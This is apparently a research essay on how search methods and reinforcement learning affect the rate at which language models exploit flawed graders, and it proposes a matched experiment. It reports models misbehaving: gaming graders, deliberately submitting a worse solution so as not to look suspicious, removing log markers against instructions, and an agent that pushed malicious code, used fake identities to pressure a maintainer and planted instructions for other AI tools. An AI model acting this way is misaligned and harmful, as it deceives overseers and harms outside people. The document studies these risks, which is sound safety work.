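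The hint did not describe the construction. The model may have learned the relevant mathematics in training and needed only a cue to look for a better answer. Gideoni and colleagues saw a similar effect when ShinkaEvolve packed circles into a square. ShinkaEvolve reached the best earlier result in all three runs with expert advice in the prompt, but in only one of three with minimal advice.

People can also widen a search by changing what it searches over. For another inequality, AlphaEvolve and all the methods Gideoni and colleagues tested had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, and every method they ran reached 0.3482 on the same budget.

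Hints are powerful because they change what the model is likely to write before any selection takes place. If a hint raises the probability of a solution from one in 100,000 to one in 100, it helps as much as drawing about 1,000 times as many samples. Hints can make exploits more likely in the same way. Lee and colleagues' instruction to make fewer claims produced in one step the exploit that their searches had failed to find under heavy optimization pressure.

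A prompt could therefore accidentally weaken the prior's protection against exploits. For instance, ShinkaEvolve's standard circle-packing prompt states the best known score and asks for a better one. On a problem where no valid answer can beat the stated score, a prompt like this might steer the model toward exploits. Running the same search with achievable and impossible targets would test this.

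## Whether reinforcement learning has already moved the prior

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so its effects are in place before any search begins, whereas a hint makes some outputs more likely only while it is in the prompt. Byrnes's case for human-like behavior covers only pretraining, but developers have since trained most models in use with reinforcement learning, often against tests and graders like those that score searches. If that training rewarded exploits, the prior may no longer give a search much protection against them.

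### How training makes a rare exploit common

In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a task, a grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The next round samples from the updated model. Best-of-n also favors high-scoring answers, but it doesn't change the model.

Suppose a model writes an exploit once in 100,000 attempts, and each round of training raises the odds of the exploit by 10 percent. After 98 rounds, the model writes it once in ten attempts. The formula for drawing a rare output shows what this does to a search:

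| Samples drawn | Chance of drawing the exploit before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 10% |
| 16 | 0.016% | 81% |
| 256 | 0.26% | Almost 100% |

Best-of-n still returns an exploit at most n times as often as a single sample does, but that limit is relative to the model after reinforcement learning. If the exploit outscores everything else, best-of-16 from that model returns it about 81,000 times as often as a single sample from the pretrained model.

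The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how to predict such changes from two measurements made before reinforcement learning starts. One is how common a behavior already is. The other is its advantage, g, which is how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives, in standard deviations of the scores within a group of answers. If L is the natural logarithm of the behavior's odds, the simplest equation of this kind is:

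dL/dt = κη · g

Here κη is a constant that depends on the training method. The model's developers fitted it on a single run and used it to predict how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. The same approach predicted whether a misbehavior would become more or less common under different reward functions, so reinforcement learning can move the prior in either direction.

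Training can reinforce only what the model writes, but it draws many samples. In a run that draws a million answers to tasks with the same flaw, an exploit that starts at one in 100,000 answers would appear about ten times, even if training never made it more likely.

A habit can also spread without earning a reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small artificial policy. It keeps the reward function fixed and varies a trait's initial frequency and its correlation with the rewarded quality. Positively correlated traits became more common, and negatively correlated ones became rarer. A coding model might similarly learn to read test files because this helps with honest debugging, which would then make it easier for the model to exploit a flaw in the tests.

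### When exploits and correct answers both pass

With pass-or-fail tests, an exploit gets the same reward as a correct program. In the simple equation, training then multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The model in the earlier example writes a correct program once in five attempts and an exploit once in a thousand. If training eliminated every failing program, about 0.5 percent of its programs would be exploits, the same share that a search using those tests already returned.

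In a real model, however, one set of weights produces every answer, so an update that favors one kind of answer also affects the others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze when this increases the share of exploits. Let p be the share of answers the tests accept and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q), and it falls while the reward rises when:

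p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

For example, if the acceptance rate rises from 50 to 60 percent while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10 to 30 percent, the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 45 to 42 percent.

Moya and colleagues identify two influences on q. First, exploits contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so the more common they are, the more they tend to spread. Second, the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones can happen to favor exploits even more, or disfavor them enough to stop the spread.

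Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, observed training with several flawed graders. The task was to explain why a security program had allowed or blocked a request, based on ten features of the request. The researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered, so they always knew an explanation's true score. One flawed grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize citing extra ones.

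After 150 updates against this grader, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.94 with the grader, but its true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. The model had learned to pad its explanations. In one, it cited eight features when only three determined the decision. Training on the exact score had raised the true score to 0.87.

Not every flaw had this effect. A grader that checked only the decision gave nearly every answer full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 updates. A version that used a language model to judge the explanations did no measurable harm. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each grader ranked the worse of two explanations above the better one, and whether it tended to score too high. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted which kind of problem would occur. The first measurement also matters for best-of-n,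 which relies on the same comparisons.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* covers a wider range of flaws. Models trained in four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes without instruction.

### Training and search on the same loopholes

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) applied training and search to the same flawed rules. They rebuilt 32 real regulations as simulations, leaving out later amendments that had closed loopholes. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote strategies for scoring well under the old rules, and its instructions did not mention loopholes. In one simulation, the score rewarded a traveler for reaching a destination cheaply. A known loophole is to book a cheaper flight that connects through the real destination and skip the last leg.

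Each method had 60 attempts per simulation. Reinforcement learning updated the model after every six attempts, and the next prompt included a new rule against each loophole it had found. Repeated prompting added rules in the same way but did not update the weights. Best-of-n drew all 60 strategies at once, and an evolutionary search combined and rewrote high-scoring ones. Liu and colleagues also tested 20 invented regulations with planted loopholes, and versions of them set in fictional worlds. The table shows the share of known loopholes each method found.

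| Method | Real regulations | Invented regulations | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Best-of-n | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

The model often refused when asked directly to "hack this system" but almost never when asked for a high score. Liu and colleagues used the direct request only to measure refusals, so the share of loopholes found can't be compared between the two requests.

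Training did modestly better than best-of-n on the real regulations and worse in the fictional worlds. Best-of-n found more than half of the real loopholes with no further training, so many of them were already on-prior. This fits the argument from knowledge, since people had written publicly about these loopholes. The experiment is weaker evidence of how far training raised the probability of any one loophole, because a loophole counted as found even if it appeared only once. A single strategy could also count for several loopholes, and one airline plan matched nine of the ten known ones.

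Training on the real regulations seems to have taught the model something general about finding loopholes. The best version trained only on those regulations found over 15 percentage points more loopholes in each of the other two sets than models trained on those sets directly. It also outperformed every search method in the table. Choosing the best of several versions makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

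### Learning to please the grader

A model could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and supply it, a tendency called *reward-seeking*. This would matter for search because such a model might look for flaws that never came up in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 that had not received safety training.

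Two copies of each checkpoint were trained on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when they described one that rewarded honesty. An earlier checkpoint did so 40 and 24 percent of the time, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leaders, the checkpoints' preferences changed comparatively little over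 training, so the trend was mostly specific to the grader.

The effect may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's training differed from o3's in many ways, so the failed replication does not show which part of o3's training mattered.

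*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to propose that training on more kinds of task can favor pleasing the grader over learning task-specific skills. A skill specific to one kind of task improves only when that kind comes up, but a strategy of pleasing the grader can earn rewards on all of them. Suppose training has 1,000 updates, and each update that rewards a behavior raises its odds by 1 percent. The odds of pleasing the grader rise by a factor of about 21,000. With ten kinds of task, each specific skill gets 100 updates and its odds rise by a factor of 2.7, while with 100 kinds it gets ten updates and the factor is 1.1. A grader-pleasing strategy that started out 10,000 times rarer than the specific skills would therefore overtake them with 100 kinds of task, but not with ten.

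Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test the hypothesis about variety. Arithmetic and careful checking also work across many tasks, so variety could strengthen honest skills just as much. Which effect is stronger depends on how often pleasing the grader earns more reward than doing the task well.

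### How often models target the grader

On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of attempts. At a rate of 40 percent, five independent attempts would include at least one such action 92 percent of the time. These rates don't describe current models in ordinary use, because OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the checkpoints lacked safety training, and the tests were meant to tempt them.

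Højmark and colleagues also describe evidence from newer models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent setup. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. This figure measures awareness of a grader, so it cannot be used as an exploit rate.

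Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A check for suspiciously high scores could miss this kind of exploit. A search that always picks the highest score would favor less cautious attempts, but if every attempt held back, the winning score might look ordinary.

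### Training against exploits

Penalizing an exploit gives it a negative advantage, so the same equation describes both its spread and its decline. But it is hard to know which answers to penalize. Moya and colleagues prove that the record of training against a fixed set of tests looks the same whether the accepted answers are correct or not, so more data from the same tests cannot reveal the exploits. Keeping the model close to its starting point cannot guarantee fewer exploits without also losing correct answers.

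One proposed remedy is to audit some accepted answers for correctness and use the results to adjust the updates. In an experiment with a language model, the share of correct answers had been falling while the reward rose, and the adjustment reversed that decline.

Liu and colleagues tried simpler defenses on three of the real regulations. With no defense, the model found 70 percent of the known loopholes during training. Making the model's sampling less random worked best, reducing this to 57 percent. Penalties for moving away from the original model left the figure between 67 and 73 percent, which isn't surprising if the original model could already find many of the loopholes.

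Adding rules against known loopholes didn't stop the model from continuing to find new loopholes over 100 rounds of training on five regulations. Its later strategies often used the same trick as earlier ones while complying with the wording of the new rules.

Training against cheating can also teach a model to recognize when cheating will be caught. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalties may change only the model's estimate of what the grader rewards, without weakening its tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. The model's behavior could then look better in tests but change under a different grader.

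The fall from 87 to 9 percent suggests that changing what a model is told can also lower exploit rates, although those models learned about the grader from training documents. Instructions in the prompt are not always enough. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent removed its log markers despite an explicit instruction not to. *Inoculation prompting* changes the instructions used in training so that they conflict less with what the grader rewards, for example by telling the model that an exploit is allowed. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly prevents reward hacking from leading to wider misbehavior.

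A lower rate per attempt may still offer little protection in a large search. The table shows the chance of drawing at least one exploit, assuming independent samples with the same exploit rate:

| Exploit rate per attempt | 16 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 4% | 48% | Almost 100% |
| 0.4% | 6% | 64% |
| 0.04% | 0.6% | 10% |

If the exploit outscores every intended solution, best-of-256 still returns it more than half the time after its rate per sample falls from 40 to 0.4 percent.

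With pass-or-fail tests, training that removes exploits helps at any search budget. In the earlier example, removing nine-tenths of the exploits without affecting correct programs would reduce the share of successful runs that return an exploit from about one in 200 to about one in 2,000.

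## Which differences decide the forecast

Reinforcement learning is one of many differences between language-model searches and older ones. A difference matters to a forecast only if reversing it, with everything else unchanged, would change how often a search returns an exploit. In the table, a *crux* is a difference that meets this test. For example, Sims's simulator ran on 1994 computers, but the same search on a faster machine would still produce creatures that fall over, so the difference in computer speed is not a crux.

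| Difference | What reversing it would change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes candidates | How common exploits are compared with intended solutions | Crux |
| Whether the evaluator errs on natural text | Whether an ordinary budget can reach an exploit | Crux |
| Training that has moved the prior | Whether a rare exploit has become common, or the opposite | Crux |
| Budget | The chance of drawing an exploit that is neither common nor hopelessly rare | Depends on other differences |
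| Credit for partial exploits | Whether a search can assemble an exploit from several changes | Depends on other differences |
| The model's knowledge of what people intended | Nothing, unless something in the loop acts on it | Depends on other differences |
| Access to the evaluator's code | Which flaws a capable proposer can find or create | Depends on other differences |
| Cost per score | The budget people can afford | Matters little |
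| How easily people notice an exploit | How long it lasts once a search has found it | Matters little to the exploit rate |

### Differences that change the forecast by themselves

If developers replaced the language model in a program search with random mutation and kept the same pass-or-fail tests, correct programs would become much rarer, while programs that pass by deleting a feature would stay easy to reach. In the earlier example of a model that writes an exploit once in a thousand attempts, about one successful run in 200 returned the exploit. If random mutation produces the exploit equally often but a correct program only once in 100,000 attempts, about 99 percent of successful runs return an exploit. GenProg's record is close to that, with 53 of 55 reported repairs wrong.

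Replacing the language model with random mutation would prevent some exploits, such as the false orders that manipulated the guards in AlphaEvolve's logic puzzle, which random mutation would hardly ever write. A language model should therefore produce fewer exploits than random mutation on coding tasks the model can usually solve, but more when another language model does the scoring.

The forecast depends on whether the evaluator errs on natural text, because that determines how much the prior can help. Best-of-256 will almost never find a flaw that only gibberish triggers, but a few samples may be enough to find one triggered by padding or a favored phrase. The experiments on process reward models and judges found mistakes on fluent text, which counts against the hopeful view for those evaluators. Wahi's example with two evaluators showed that measuring how far a search moves from the prior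 does not settle the question.

Training affects the forecast because two models with similar abilities can have very different habits. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which describes a model for machine-learning engineering, reports an example from reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. Some models, especially the smaller ones, randomly shuffled the sample submission supplied with a task and submitted the result as their solution. The developers then had another language model check each program before it ran, and penalized any exploit it detected. Without that penalty, the shuffling trick would already have been common at the start of a search using one of these models.

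The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, analysed its cybersecurity tests and found that every model tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. It concludes that training methods, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating. A forecast therefore requires measuring how often the particular model used in a search writes exploits, not just knowing that the model is capable.

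### Differences that matter only in combination

The sampling budget matters when an exploit outscores the intended solutions and is neither very common nor very rare. Raising the number of samples from 16 to 60,000 changes the chance of drawing an exploit by at least 10 percentage points if the model writes it somewhere between about once in 7 attempts and once in 570,000. This range is wide, so budget will often matter. But a search will probably find a more common exploit even with 16 samples, and will probably miss a much rarer one even with 60,000. If the exploit can only tie with correct programs, a larger budget does not raise its share of the successful runs on a given task.

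Rewarding partial exploits matters if an exploit takes several changes and the search builds on earlier winners. Layzell's circuits needed this partial credit. The missing slice took only one edit, so partial credit made no difference there. It cannot help best-of-n, which does not build on earlier winners. A language model needs partial credit less than random mutation does, because the model can make several related changes at once.

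Partial credit does not guarantee that a search will find an exploit. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with lists of claims, dropping one useless claim could have raised the search's objective by up to about 1.2 standard deviations of accuracy on the credit-scoring dataset, but the lists did not get shorter. Lee and colleagues consider the most direct test to be a search that is given the number of claims, but they have not run it.

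A model's knowledge of what people intended protects against exploits if the model uses it to avoid writing them or a reviewer uses it to reject them, but it has no effect on a selection rule that uses only the score. Suppose one sample in 100 is an exploit that outscores every intended solution. Best-of-256 then returns an exploit 92 percent of the time. A reviewer that removes nine in ten exploits before selection reduces this to about 23 percent, if it misses exploits independently of one another. If it always misses the same kind of exploit, the search will still return those.

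Models can take actions that they describe as harmful when asked. During a UK AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this in simulation. They edited the summary of the model's earlier work to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such edits, the model answered more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even after 16 edits, it attacked in every replay they observed.

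When they also added a section explicitly ordering the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. The order had a much larger effect than evidence from which the model could infer the limit. The replays involved no selection among candidates, so the gap between what the model knew and how it acted was already present in its own behavior, and selecting by score would do nothing to close it.

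Access to the evaluator's code can mean permission to read it, run it or change it. Reading the code helps only a proposer that understands it, so it wouldn't help random mutation. Permission to change the evaluator's files helps both kinds of proposer. GenProg, for example, deleted the trusted output. Hiding the code would therefore make some exploits harder for a language model to plan, but would leave those that a search can reach by trial and error.

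Running the evaluator gives a model feedback before it commits to an answer. When Lee and colleagues allowed this on Madelon, an artificial dataset, the average number of claims fell from 25.6 to 14.8, while the share of tested claims that passed hardly changed. Two runs of an identical setup had differed by at most about 11 percent, so the 42 percent fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The model had moved toward the exploit that searches without access to the evaluator missed. On an electricity dataset, however, the number of claims rose from 8.9 to 11.1, so access alone does not predict how a model will use it.

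### Differences that matter little

How hard each score is to obtain has no separate effect once the budget is fixed. Human judgments are far harder to obtain than simulator scores, but the robot still exploited them by holding its claw in front of the camera.

How easily people notice an exploit also has little effect on whether a search finds it, because people usually look at the result afterward. Searches found both the falling creatures in Sims's work, which anyone watching could see, and the false byte counts in the cache rules, which someone had to inspect the code to notice. Noticeability does affect repair, since people can fix an evaluator only after they notice the flaw. Conspicuous exploits are also more likely to become anecdotes, which adds to the problem of the missing denominator.

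Wahi describes an exploit that raised the pass rate on 47 contract-analysis cases from 68.1 to 100 percent. One way to make some exploits easier to notice is to include a *canary*, a test case whose reference answer is deliberately wrong. A system that does the task properly should fail it, so a pass suggests that the system has seen the answers. But a more selective exploit could avoid the canary, and a smaller increase in the pass rate might look like real progress.

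### From an exploit to serious harm

The exploit rate says little about damage. A cache policy that keeps every token wastes memory, and an empty list fails to sort anything. Several more things have to happen before an exploit does serious harm, and the prior affects only some of them:

| Further step | Does the prior affect it? |
|---|---|
| The output acts on something outside the test | Hardly. People decide what to run and what it can reach. |
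| The exploit does damage as well as scoring well | Yes. The prior affects which kinds of exploit the model writes. |
| The exploit gets past other checks | Partly. Fluent and familiar tactics are more likely to persuade people. |
| The exploit spreads or persists | Partly. People decide what to copy and reuse, but a model may also try to spread code. |
| People cannot stop or reverse it in time | Partly. It depends on monitoring, backups and the model's abilities. |

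Gibberish that a reward model wrongly scores highly usually fails at the second step, because it does nothing when someone reads it. A program is more dangerous because it can act when it runs. Wahi points out that selection can also contribute to persistence. A prompt can make an exploit common, selection can make it more common, and training on the selected outputs can then make it a lasting part of the model's behavior.

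A catastrophe would require very large-scale damage that people could not contain. Causing such damage would take access, resources and continuing activity, none of which a high score in a sandbox provides. A best-of-n search ends when it returns its answer, so any further activity must come from a program or agent that people let run.

The UK AISI incident shows how far a model can get when some of these barriers are missing. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, using seven models. The testers deliberately left internet access on and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. That model took at least one such action in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*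 (2026).

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It then created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to plant instructions to trick other people's AI coding tools. The maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm, but the first report warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

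Fraudsters and hackers have long used fake identities, persuasion and malicious code, and people have written about all of these at length, so a prior that favors what people do does not make such tactics improbable. The incident is therefore good evidence that on-prior behavior can be dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about search, because Mythos 5 was acting as an agent. It chose each action based on earlier results, and no evaluator picked the best of many complete attempts.

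A search over agents would add a further risk, because an agent with real access can do damage while the search is still generating candidates, even if the search later discards that attempt. If 9 in 43 runs include an unauthorized action, 16 independent runs have about a 98 percent chance of including at least one. The real runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

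The task's difficulty may also have contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. UK AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although some agents broke them even with the correct instructions.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs, compared with 0.3 percent for the later Mythos 5.1. The difference may reflect better alignment, but the newer Anthropic models also recognized alignment tests more often. GPT-6 Astra tried in 32 percent of runs, which is hard to interpret because in 89 percent it wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated.

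When they held back from an attack, Opus 5 and several other models mostly reasoned that it would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 more often cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. This suggests that obstacles in the environment were much of what stopped those three models, and that easier access could have led to more attacks.

### The missing experiment

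No published experiment has compared old and new proposers on the same flawed evaluator and counted every exploit. Oved and colleagues came closest, by comparing evolutionary search with independent samples from the same model. The scheduling exploit was the top-scoring solution in 3 of the 120 evolutionary runs. None of the 8,000 independent samples can have contained it, because the best of them scored far lower.

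The numbers are too small to show that evolution found an exploit sampling could not. If the exploit appears about once in 8,000 proposals under either method, there is still a 37 percent chance that none of 8,000 independent samples contains it. Oved and colleagues also did not test random mutation, or the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

A matched experiment would give the same starting program, selection rule and number of scored candidates to each of three proposers:

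- random mutation
- a base model, fresh from pretraining
- the same model after reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a model to follow instructions before they apply reinforcement learning, so a fourth group should use the model from between the two stages. Otherwise, either kind of training could explain a difference between the base and final models.

The task must be simple enough for random mutation to solve sometimes, perhaps in a small programming language. The evaluator should contain several planted flaws. One flaw could let a program print the expected answers, a trick any programmer knows. Another could be an arbitrary bug invented for the experiment, so no training text describes it. A third could take four separate changes to exploit, with partial credit in half the runs and none in the other half.

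The size of the edits also matters. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) trained a language model to make weak, medium or strong changes to a written description of a program, and compared the results across 252 fixed-budget searches. Edits in ordinary language preserved more of the parent program's fitness when the change in behavior was small to moderate. The matched experiment should record how much each edit changes a program's behavior, because a language model might find fewer exploits simply by making smaller changes.

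Researchers would check every candidate, including those that lost, with a second evaluator that lacks the planted flaws. They would classify each exploit by the flaw it used and by whether it appeared in one edit or built up over several. People should also read a random sample of the winning programs in case the evaluator has flaws that nobody planted. If programs can run their own searches, every object they score must count toward the budget.

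Each proposer also needs a run in which the search picks parents at random rather than by score. This would show how many exploits the proposer writes without selection and how many appear only because the search favors high scores.

The experiment needs enough runs to detect rare exploits. Researchers would need about 160 runs of each proposer to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing one whose runs end in an exploit 2.5 percent of the time from one with a rate of 10 percent. With 200 candidates per run, the three main groups would need 96,000 scored candidates, not counting the extra group and the versions without selection. That scale is feasible, since Oved and colleagues' main comparison used 600 runs of 200 proposals, or 120,000 in total.

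The results would favor different views:

| Result | View it would favor |
|---|---|
| All proposers exploit the invented bug at similar rates when selection is on, and rarely when it is off | The argument from selection |
| The language models exploit familiar flaws more often than random mutation does, even without selection | The argument from knowledge |
| The base model returns far fewer exploits of every kind, even at the largest budget | The protective prior |
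| The base model rarely returns exploits, but the model after reinforcement learning often does | The view that training has already moved the prior |
| Exploits that need four changes appear only with partial credit | The view that step-by-step search can escape the prior |

The base model might avoid the invented bug but still print the expected answers. That would support the protective prior for one kind of flaw and the argument from knowledge for another, so the count for each flaw would be more informative than the total.

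The choice of flaws could also decide the outcome. The language model's prior would look protective if the evaluator's flaws were obscure rounding errors, but useless if an answer file were in plain view. Researchers could reduce this problem by using flaws from real evaluators and repeating the experiment with a process reward model and a language-model judge. Random mutation would mostly give those two graders gibberish to score, so the comparison would also test whether they make their worst mistakes on text that a language model is likely to write or on text that it is unlikely to write.
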